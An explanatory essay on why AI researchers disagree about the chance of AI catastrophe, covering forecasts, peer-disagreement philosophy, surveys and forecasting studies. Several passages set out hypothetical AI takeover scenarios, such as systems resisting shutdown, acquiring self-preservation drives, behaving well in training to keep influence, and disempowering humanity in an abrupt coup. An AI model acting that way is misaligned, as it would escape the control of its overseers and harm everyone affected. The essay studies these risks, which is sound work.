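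An AI met the stricter terms in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. It worked from the official wording of the problems, and the contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took up to three days. According to comments under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved as "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

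Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although he too had said that an AI probably wouldn't win gold. He had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano himself first proposed these weights. A reader objected that doubling was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the proposal to a footnote.

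Even the full doubling would not make 99% reasonable for someone who started by trusting the two forecasters equally. With two thirds of the weight on 99% and one third on 15%, the middle of Christiano's 2023 range for doom, the average is 71%. It would take seven independent forecasts, each favouring the same person by two to one, to move from even odds to better than 99 to 1 that this person was the more reliable forecaster.

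The result is also only weak evidence about AI catastrophe. Christiano said in advance that gold might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The medal wasn't a great leap by 2025 standards either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The result therefore gives no reason to fault Christiano's 4%.

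The two men had trouble finding anything better to bet on. Yudkowsky said that the world economy was more likely to double within four years, at some point before the world ended, on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect only once the end was too close for such growth to happen first.

### How Anna Salamon earned Yudkowsky's deference

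Yudkowsky has described what it took for him to treat someone as a peer. He and his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. He thought they should write a careful script for local discussion groups to follow, while she wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. He explained that he expected an improvised lesson to fail and didn't think they would learn much from the failure. She understood this and still disagreed. They spent about two months on the script, and when an experienced group leader tried it, it failed miserably.

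He and Salamon often disagreed, and he noticed that he had judged himself more likely to be right even when she had heard and understood his reasons. He concluded that this was a mistake, because he was not particularly better than she was at telling which of two people was thinking more clearly. He did not conclude that she was usually right, since he hadn't been keeping count of who won. From then on he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she had heard him out and was still unconvinced.

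Judged by reputation, Salamon would not have counted as Yudkowsky's peer. Yudkowsky says that any outsider at the time would have thought his record of teaching rationality more impressive than hers, which was partly why he trusted himself over her.

Yudkowsky also gives some weight to the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recognised the importance of AI alignment three years before he did. Yudkowsky had been confident that Bostrom should leave academia, but Bostrom went on to found a successful research institute there. Yudkowsky still doubts that it is useful to study AI systems limited to answering questions, but he reconsiders the idea from time to time because Bostrom thinks it may matter. Giving Bostrom's view equal weight would require a much larger concession.

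On Yudkowsky's account, a colleague earns this standing by understanding his reasons, still disagreeing and turning out to be right. No colleague can do that on whether AI will cause catastrophe before it is too late. But Salamon did it in a dispute about teaching, and the result affected how Yudkowsky treated her judgment in general. A pessimist who reasons the same way should let colleagues earn her deference through disputes over experiments, research plans and shorter-term forecasts, and would have to keep track of the disputes she lost.

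## Testing the claim that dissenters have missed the argument

A pessimist can accept that her colleagues judge hard questions as well as she does and still believe they have missed a decisive argument about AI. If she is right, their lower estimates are weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Several prominent alignment researchers have said something like this about their own field.

### What they think the field is missing

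In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans in *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*. The hard bit he had in mind is the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to carry over to many new kinds of problems, but whatever made it behave well in training won't. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough. He thought most researchers were working on something else. He didn't consider the problem extraordinarily difficult, and said he was pessimistic because so few people were trying to solve it.

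A month earlier, Yudkowsky (2022) had published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He attributed other people's optimism to a pattern he saw throughout the history of science, in which a bright-eyed young scientist takes on a problem, ignores the warnings of cynical veterans, and learns by failing that it is much harder than he thought. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky argued, the first serious failure kills everybody, so nobody lives to become a veteran. He told researchers to become cynical straight away. He also wrote that a peer of his could have written the list from scratch, without prompting, and he thought nobody else had shown that they could.

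In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He gives no probability of doom there, but he offers two explanations of why his colleagues work on easy problems. One is selection. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves, while Bob works on an easy one, has something to show for it, and keeps his funding. The other is that people flinch. Carol glimpses the hard problem, can't see where to start, turns back to something easier, and then finds a justification.

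### Four things "missed" could mean

These complaints conflate four situations. A colleague may never have heard the argument for doom, or he may have misunderstood it. He may understand it and have a reply. Or he may understand it, have no decisive reply, and give it less weight than the pessimist does. He has missed the argument, in the ordinary sense, only in the first two situations.

Soares was judging research plans, and a plan can miss the sharp left turn just by failing to address it. But a researcher who thinks a sharp left turn is unlikely has a reason for a lower estimate of doom, even if he has no plan for surviving the turn. Soares recognizes this distinction in an imagined conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar. He allows that Hebbar may not believe the problem is real, and says he'd be interested to hear why, but complains that this is an objection to the problem's existence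 and not a solution. That complaint is fair when judging who is working on the problem, but a pessimist estimating the likelihood of doom needs to consider the objection.

Nearly all the conversations in the post are imaginary. Soares warned readers that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals, and he had shown only a few of the dialogues to the people in them. One section quotes Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman directly. Gorman called Soares's earlier article about the sharp left turn excellent. She agreed that AI systems gain capabilities more easily than they gain an understanding of human values, but she hoped that some methods developed on today's systems would generalise. Soares doubted that her project addressed the hard problem, but she clearly knew his argument and accepted much of it.

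### How much unfamiliarity explains

Some people who work on AI haven't encountered the arguments. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about one in six worked in industry. Only ten (about 9%) were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

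Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He next gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random, and asked about the statements again. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. It is central to most arguments that AI will cause catastrophe, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

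People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

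His data support that only weakly. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well, so the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to roughly three people. The correlation between knowing the idea and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The ten safety researchers alone may have produced much of that correlation, since they knew the ideas best and were by far the most worried. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

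The reading experiment tested the explanation more directly. If people were unworried mainly because they hadn't seen the argument, reading it should have worried them. Three of the four texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention artificial general intelligence. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. An excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

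People can also agree with an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on a five-point scale of agreement, and academics averaged 3.35. That gap is small given how differently the two groups rated their knowledge of the theory.

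A pessimist could use Field's results to give less weight to surveys of machine learning researchers in general. She can't use them to discount alignment researchers, nearly all of whom know these ideas. One respondent to Bensinger's survey answered 98% and another answered about 2%, and it is unlikely that they differed because one of them had never heard of instrumental convergence.

### The independence principle

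If a colleague knows the argument and still disagrees, the pessimist needs evidence against his judgment to discount his view. Under the independence principle, that evidence can't come from the reasoning behind her own estimate. Later papers quote the principle as Christensen (2011) worded it in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Christensen thinks the basic difference between steadfast and conciliatory philosophers is how they think people should assess a dissenter's credentials.

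Christensen's *Formulating Independence* explains that the principle is meant to stop people from begging the question. If the pessimist decides a colleague must be wrong because she went through her argument again and it still led to doom, she is relying on the same argument that his dissent calls into question. She would have reached the same conclusion about him if the argument were unsound and she hadn't noticed.

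Independence leads naturally to conciliationism. If everything the pessimist is allowed to consider suggests that her colleague is as well informed and careful as she is, she has no permissible reason to think he is more likely to be mistaken than she is. Lord grants in *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* that this step looks very plausible.

Applied to a colleague who gives a low estimate of doom, the principle treats the four situations differently.

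| What she thinks of him | What she may use as evidence | Whether she may discount his estimate |
|---|---|---|
| He hasn't met the argument | He can't say what it is | Yes, if people on both sides think the argument matters |
| He has misunderstood it | His account of it conflicts with its author's own text | Yes, as far as the misunderstanding affects his estimate |
| He understands it and has a reply | A mistake that someone with no view on doom could confirm, such as a misreported experiment | Only because of that mistake |
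| He understands it and gives it less weight | A poor record on similar questions, or a bias that she doesn't share | Only because of that record or bias |

The condition about both sides is needed because not knowing an argument makes someone a worse judge only if the argument is worth knowing. A researcher who hasn't seen a numerologist's proof that AI will kill us, for example, is no worse a judge of AI. As evidence that her argument is worth knowing, the pessimist can point out that researchers with much lower estimates have studied it and written long replies, which they probably wouldn't have written if they thought it irrelevant. She can't use the argument's correctness as evidence for this.

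She also has to be careful about what she calls a misunderstanding. If she assumes that anyone who really understood the sharp left turn would be alarmed by it, she will conclude that every unconvinced colleague has misunderstood it, and will dismiss people for disagreeing with her. Yudkowsky's standard for a peer has the same flaw, because someone who thinks half of his list is wrong wouldn't have written it from scratch, however well they understood the subject.

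The argument about bright-eyed young scientists satisfies the independence principle, because it draws on the history of science and doesn't depend on any assumption about how AI works. It gives the pessimist a reason to discount people who expect their first idea for aligning superintelligence to succeed. But many of her colleagues don't expect that. Some put the chance of extinction at 50% and have already allowed for a lot of unexpected difficulty.

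### Objections to independence

In some cases the principle seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose you see a stranger slip a drug that causes confusion into your friend's coffee. Your friend drinks it and then denies that anyone drugged him. What you saw is your reason both for believing he was drugged and for distrusting his judgment, so under the principle you must ignore it when deciding how far to trust him. Yet it would be foolish to treat him as an equally good judge of what happened. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives several counterexamples to the principle and argues that they also defeat a revised version of it.

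The coffee case is relevant because Yudkowsky's argument for doom includes a claim about his critics. In *AGI Ruin* he says that the field of AI safety isn't making real progress and couldn't recognise it if it were. If he is right, doom is more likely and the field's lower estimates are less trustworthy. A pessimist might therefore compare herself to the person who saw the drug go into the coffee.

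A passer-by with no opinion about your friend could have seen the stranger and would agree that your friend is in no state to judge. The comparison fails because a passer-by would have to accept much of Yudkowsky's case for doom before agreeing that the field can't recognise progress. His evidence for that is mostly that the field spends its time on work he thinks won't prevent the catastrophe he expects.

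Christensen admits that it is also hard to say which reasoning the principle excludes. Suppose a pessimist has two separate arguments for doom, one from evolution and one from governments' failure to cooperate, and her colleague rejects both. If independence excludes only the argument they are discussing, she can treat his rejection of the second as a reason to discount his judgment of the first, and then do the same in reverse. To prevent this, the principle has to exclude everything that supports her estimate. But the more it excludes, the less she has left to judge him by, which was Ann's difficulty with Beth.

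Christensen replied in 2011 that independence, properly understood, doesn't have the bad consequences critics feared, and that some of the difficulties also affect less conciliatory views. A pessimist who rejects independence altogether can discount a colleague because his reply seems bad to her. But, as with Kelly's early view, she can't show that her dismissal is reasonable without first settling which of them is right.

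### Explaining dissent by motives

A pessimist could use Wentworth's two explanations to discount dissenters who understand the argument and have replies to it, since a biased person's replies are weaker evidence. But she needs evidence of bias that doesn't assume the dissenters are wrong.

The selection explanation passes that test only in part. Anyone can check whether funders prefer projects that produce quick results. But Wentworth notes that selection would favour easy work whether or not it was the right work to do. To conclude from funders' preferences that researchers are ignoring the real problem, he has to assume that the tractable projects don't address it. He takes this as given and refers readers to arguments elsewhere, including Soares's post.

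He describes a special case that is easier to check. An imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, and adopts a distorted version of Paul's views because, read loosely, they permit racing. This is a good reason to distrust a company's official position, but it doesn't explain why Paul holds his views, which he held before Sam consulted him.

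The idea that people flinch is harder to test. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if you argue him out of the first. If the pessimist believes this, every reply will look like another rationalisation, and she will be unable to discover that one is good. There is some independent evidence that flinching happens. One reader recalled that five years earlier, researchers openly said that the real problems were too difficult and that they would work on something else because they had to eat. But those researchers had looked at the hard problems and lost hope of solving them, so they are unlikely to be the people giving low estimates.

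Lewis asks anyone who explains away a group of experts like this, "How are you better?" A bias that affects both sides gives neither an advantage, and people who have spent their careers warning of catastrophe also have reasons not to notice if they were wrong. He is especially suspicious of explanations so general that they leave their author without any peers. A reader of Wentworth's post made a similar point by parody, retelling the story of Sam with a researcher called John, who can either engage carefully with other people's work or dismiss it provocatively, and picks whichever takes less effort.

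Parts of Wentworth's account can be checked, and at least one appears to be wrong. He blamed the field's weakness on recruiting ordinary science undergraduates through university clubs. A commenter from MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates. A reviewer of the post also said Wentworth had got the background of MATS participants wrong, and argued that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation.

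### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Christiano is a good test of whether dissenters have missed the argument, because he answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks. His reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

The points he agrees with show that he knows the case for doom. He accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this might happen as an abrupt coup. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He agrees that a capable system with almost any motives might behave well in training to keep its influence over the world. He also thinks no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes.

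Christiano has replies on many of the disputed points. For example, Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano agrees, but says Yudkowsky often slides from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything useful before that try. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. He thinks the danger is that nothing forces companies to wait until they have learned enough.

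Like Barnett and his colleagues, he finds the comparison with evolution weak because developers can deliberately shape an AI system. He considers animal breeding a better analogy. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits across the range of human behaviour we see today. He thinks the method could eventually break down, but at a level far beyond human ability.

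Christiano responds to the sharp left turn by arguing that developers train systems continuously as their intelligence gradually increases, so good behaviour never has to survive one drastic jump from low intelligence to high. Soares responded to this kind of argument a month later. He expects many of an AI's gains in ability to come from outside training, in the same way that much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. Training then could not correct the system's motives while its abilities grew. By this stage, each side has taken account of the other's argument, and they disagree about where an AI's abilities will come from.

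Elsewhere Christiano gives the same evidence less weight than Yudkowsky does. MIRI tried to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, and failed. Yudkowsky counts this as a sign that corrigibility may be unworkable. Christiano says it is not much evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers could train powerful AI largely by imitating human thought. Christiano considers these doubts plausible but thinks progress in language models has brought the chances nearer to even.

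A pessimist can fairly object that Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. She may want reasons for judgments such as "I think this is clearly overconfident." He may also have misread Yudkowsky in places. He says so himself about one item on AI systems cooperating with each other, and a commenter who agreed with nearly all of his post interpreted another item differently. The pessimist may correct him on those points without breaking the independence principle, but she shouldn't expect his estimate to move far, because he says most of the points on his list aren't central to his hopes for alignment.

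Christiano makes the same accusation against Yudkowsky. He says that *AGI Ruin* doesn't engage with the most serious proposals for solving alignment, and that Yudkowsky is mostly ignorant of the state of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He also disputes that nobody else could have written such a list. He says a report from the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that only about half of those ten also appear there. If so, Christiano comes close to meeting even Yudkowsky's standard for a peer, and he still doesn't think doom is nearly certain.

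### Decisive arguments, known and unknown

Lewis proposes two checks for anyone who thinks she has an argument that refutes the experts. The right check depends on whether the experts already know the argument.

If they do, she should doubt that it is decisive. His example is a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage makes employers fire low-paid workers, and concludes that it must be bad policy. Economists know the argument too, and a poll of 38 of them was fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment for low-skilled workers. They have presumably learned other things that the student hasn't.

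The example doesn't fit the pessimist exactly, because she isn't a beginner and may know everything her colleagues know. But alignment researchers have been familiar for years with the comparison with evolution, the need to succeed on the first critical try, and the tendency of agents to resist shutdown. If any of these arguments were decisive, it would be strange that so many people who had studied it for so long still put the probability of catastrophe at 20% or 50%.

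Lewis advises a pessimist with a new argument to publish it. Until then, she should hold the credence she expects her peers to reach after reading it, with some allowance for people's fondness for their own ideas. If her peers then move towards her view, she was right about the argument's strength. If they barely move, she should think less of the argument rather than conclude that they can't understand it. This works best if she writes down beforehand which colleagues she expects to convince, since she could otherwise explain away any result.

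The publication of *AGI Ruin* tested much of Yudkowsky's case in this way. Christiano accepted many of its premises but not its level of confidence. One commenter told Yudkowsky that the list had made him think alignment was less difficult, because he had expected new obstacles and found none. These are a few reactions from people who chose to write them down, and new ideas can take years to spread. Still, the reactions suggest that the list contained little that informed readers hadn't already considered.

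Yudkowsky might reply that his writing doesn't contain the strongest version of his argument. Another commenter, who had debated him, recalled him saying many times that he found his ideas hard to explain. The commenter thought that someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found it easier. People can know things they struggle to explain, so this isn't conclusive. But an insight Yudkowsky can't convey gives other pessimists no reason to share his confidence unless they already trust him.

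The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne raises a different problem, which is that on any controversial subject there are probably good counterarguments you haven't met. The discussion of Christiano's post contains an example. When *AGI Ruin* came out, one researcher privately wrote his own list of disagreements with it, and he revealed it only after Christiano published. Eleven of his points were also on Christiano's list, but some weren't. No pessimist could have answered his list until he shared it. A reply evidently written by Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and urged people with such objections to speak up. Wentworth says that responding to every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages that nobody will ever write.

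Ballantyne's point applies equally to optimists. Christiano himself complains that most of the arguments behind Yudkowsky's views have never been written down publicly, so a colleague who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has probably missed some good arguments for doom. But allowing for unmet arguments lowers a near-certain researcher's estimate by more than it raises the colleague's. Suppose each sees a 10% chance that the arguments they haven't met would bring them to 50%, and otherwise expects to keep their current estimate. If neither has already allowed for this, the colleague goes from 10% to 14%, and the pessimist goes from 99% to about 94%.

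### Stating the reply

Before a pessimist says that a colleague has missed the argument, she can try to state his reply in terms that he accepts. This is often called an ideological Turing test. In a strict version, she writes out his position, somebody mixes her account with accounts by people who hold it, and other dissenters try to pick out hers. In a simpler version, she sends him a one-page account of his position and asks what she got wrong.

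A researcher who thinks a colleague has missed the argument can test her own understanding by trying to describe his reply to it. If she can't, she doesn't know whether he overlooked the argument or has an answer she never understood. If she can, she may still be right that his reply fails, but she can no longer say that he missed the argument.

Leading pessimists haven't shown that they can pass their critics' ideological Turing tests. Soares wrote that he was putting less effort into passing his colleagues' tests than would be virtuous. Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky could pass one for people who disagree with him. In an earlier exchange about one of Christiano's proposals, Yudkowsky said he didn't claim he could pass one for Christiano's view. Christiano replied that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, but not with his account of Christiano's current beliefs.

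To pass the test, a pessimist would have to write roughly that Christiano agrees the first critical try has to succeed, but expects weaker systems to teach researchers a lot beforehand and to help with the research, and thinks training will keep shaping the systems' motives as they improve. She could then see that he understands her argument and has answered it. Under the independence principle, she can't discount his estimate just because his answer doesn't convince her.

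## Exchanging arguments and seeing who moves

A pessimist who can state a colleague's reply may still not know everything he knows. When she first hears that he puts the chance of doom at 30%, either of them may have seen results the other hasn't. If he is still at 30% after they compare evidence and arguments, unshared evidence explains less of the gap between their estimates, and a mistake by one of them explains more.

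Suppose a researcher thinks AI catastrophe is very likely, and a colleague gives a lower estimate. Before they talk, she thinks there is an 80% chance that his estimate is lower only because he lacks some of her evidence, a 10% chance that he has misjudged the evidence, and a 10% chance that she has. They go through all the evidence and he doesn't change his estimate. If this rules out the first explanation and fits the other two equally well, the chance that the mistake is hers rises from 10% to 50%. If her estimate would be 99% had she judged the evidence correctly and 30% had she not, it falls from about 92% to about 65%, even if he told her nothing about AI that she didn't already know. A real conversation wouldn't fully rule out the first explanation, because researchers can't share every hunch they have formed in years of work.

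### Aumann's theorem

In ideal conditions, two people shouldn't still disagree after they tell each other their credences, even without giving their reasons. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Having the same priors means that they would have the same credences if they had the same evidence. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

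The proof is short. Say the pessimist's credence in doom is p and her colleague's is q. Let C be the set of possible situations that fit everything that is common knowledge between them. Within C, she might have any of several bodies of evidence, E1, E2 and so on. Her credence must be p on every one of them, or p wouldn't be common knowledge. If she knew only C, her credence would therefore be

P(doom given C) = P(E1 given C) × p + P(E2 given C) × p + … = p,

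because the probabilities of the different bodies of evidence add up to 1. The same sum over his possible evidence gives q. But two people with the same priors who knew only C would have the same credence, so p equals q.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagine John and Mary each glimpsing a car as it speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Each should treat the other's opinion as evidence of something the other saw or knows. If they keep announcing their revised opinions, they eventually agree and stop changing their minds, even if neither explains their reasons. If Mary has better eyesight, both should give her impression more weight.

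In these conditions, nobody can predict which way the other person will differ from them. If Mary has just said that the car is three years old, her best guess of John's next answer must also be three years. Similarly, if a pessimist tells her colleague that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, she should expect his next estimate to average 99%. Since he can't go above 100%, she can give at most a 2% chance to his answering 50% or lower, but in practice she can often be almost sure that he will.

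AI researchers don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but some of these failures explain less of their disagreement than they seem to. Their credences are rarely common knowledge, because they mean different things by catastrophe and don't always say whether a figure allows for other people's views. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also stop people from making their honest credences common knowledge. However, Cowen and Hanson point to later results that need only high confidence, not common knowledge. If two people each see a small chance that they have misheard each other or that one of them is insincere, their estimates can still differ only slightly, so doubts this small can't explain why one researcher is at 99% and another at 30%.

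Researchers also aren't perfect reasoners. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats what the employees tell her as data and tries to correct for their biases. Two such executives still wouldn't knowingly contradict each other in their companies' official statements. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considered people who want to reason ideally but lack the computing power. If they accept a few simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about an average error, which is the same in every possible state of the world, so private information about AI has no bearing on it. Hanson's result suggests that a lasting dispute about AI catastrophe comes from disagreement about who reasons worse.

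The assumption of common priors matters most. Some theorists hold that rational people must share priors, others that any prior is rational, and many take a position in between. If the pessimist and her colleague have different priors, both could reason perfectly and still disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people in real disputes often have a prior belief that they reason better than others. Because people disapprove of such priors in everyone else, Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreements dishonest, though they think self-deception usually keeps people from noticing their own dishonesty. A pessimist could defend 99% by assuming from the start that she reasons better, but her colleague could defend 30% the same way.

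### The 2021 dialogues

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo debated in writing how difficult alignment is. In the same series, Yudkowsky held dialogues with others, including Christiano; Ajeya Cotra, who had built a model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive; and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. The participants published the logs.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much one can conclude from a general theory of goal-directed behaviour. Yudkowsky thought it was enough for his purposes that people roughly weigh outcomes by how likely and how attractive they are. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was drawing far more from the theory than that evidence could justify.

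Yudkowsky's main dispute with Christiano and Cotra was over how gradual AI progress would be. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a core that a system can reach quickly. He takes human evolution as fairly strong evidence for this, since a smoother route is imaginable but nobody has seen one. Christiano is much less confident that such a core exists. Natural selection wasn't optimizing for powerful abilities, so it may have produced them suddenly, whereas developers who are trying to build them could get there step by step.

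Shah and Yudkowsky discussed how alignment might fail. Shah also helped a reader correct a summary of Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano. The reader had traced the dispute to the supposed core of intelligence, and the corrected version added that Christiano trusts conclusions drawn from such abstractions less than Yudkowsky does. Christiano extrapolates measures of what AI systems can do, while Yudkowsky reasons from a general picture of minds. By default they made predictions about different things, so their views were hard to test against each other. The Olympiad forecasts were a rare case in which both made predictions about the same thing.

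Some participants conceded points of detail. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone because surviving humans could build a rival to it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, replied that he had somehow overlooked this reason. Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than implied by the view he defended against Hanson in 2008, but he took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the parts of his view he is sure of.

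None of Yudkowsky's four main partners in the dialogues is known to have announced a new estimate of doom because of them. More than a year later, Christiano put the probability at 10–20% and Yudkowsky apparently put it above 90%, so months of argument between people who took each other seriously had not brought their estimates close together.

### Two studies with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its 2022 tournament partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential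 risk* that neither group had materially moved the other after four months.

The tournament was a poor test of arguments about AI, because participants had dozens of other questions to answer. One participant recalled that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. A biologist said they had just gone along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second study in April and May 2023 that dealt only with AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes,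 meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
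| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

All the estimates are medians. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" covers extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being.

The concerned group moved by five percentage points, a fifth of the original gap. But the odds it gave were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. Many participants also said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

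The institute found moderate evidence that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explained the groups' disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. Such a claim is central to many high estimates, so the sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the reasoning that connected them.

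Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap either. A typical pair of participants were 22.7 points apart, and learning the answer to one of the best cruxes in 2030 would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average. The groups also cared about different cruxes, so settling one group's doubts would often not change the other's views. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

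The larger disagreements were about the long run: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The groups also viewed history differently. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. Christiano and Yudkowsky had differed over abstract arguments in a similar way.

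A commenter on the study suggested that concerned researchers need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can just point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to move a group of clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough.

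A researcher who is 99% sure of catastrophe disagrees with the concerned group almost as much as that group disagreed with the sceptics, measured in odds. The group's initial median of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and her odds of 99 to 1 are about 300 times as high. After eight weeks of argument, the group's median was slightly further from her estimate.

### The argument over the 2025 book

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, critics who shared their alarm still rejected their near-certainty. One blogger who reviewed it estimated about a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that present training methods would leave those agents catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance that researchers would then fail to fix the problem. The reviewer also gave roughly even odds that no frightening near miss would make governments stop in time, and an 80% chance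 that the AI would be able to kill everyone. Multiplying these estimates gave a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI, which the reviewer called insanely high. The reviewer also pointed out that putting every stage at 90% would give only 59%.

A defender of the pessimists objected that the stages shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent, because anyone who is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the others. The reviewer had said that each estimate assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and estimates of that kind can be multiplied. But the objection could still raise the 59%, because one safeguard's failure may be a sign that the next will fail too. If the five stages were 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 99%, the total would be about 82%. It couldn't exceed 90%, because the total can't be higher than the least likely stage. To reach 95% overall, a pessimist has to be at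 least 95% sure of every stage. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out one stage by making their claim conditional on somebody building superintelligence.

The defender also disputed the reviewer's view that training shapes AI systems much more reliably than evolution shaped people. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. This shows that training can produce a goal its designers didn't intend, but not how often that happens in large models trained on far more varied tasks, which is what Barnett and his colleagues dispute.

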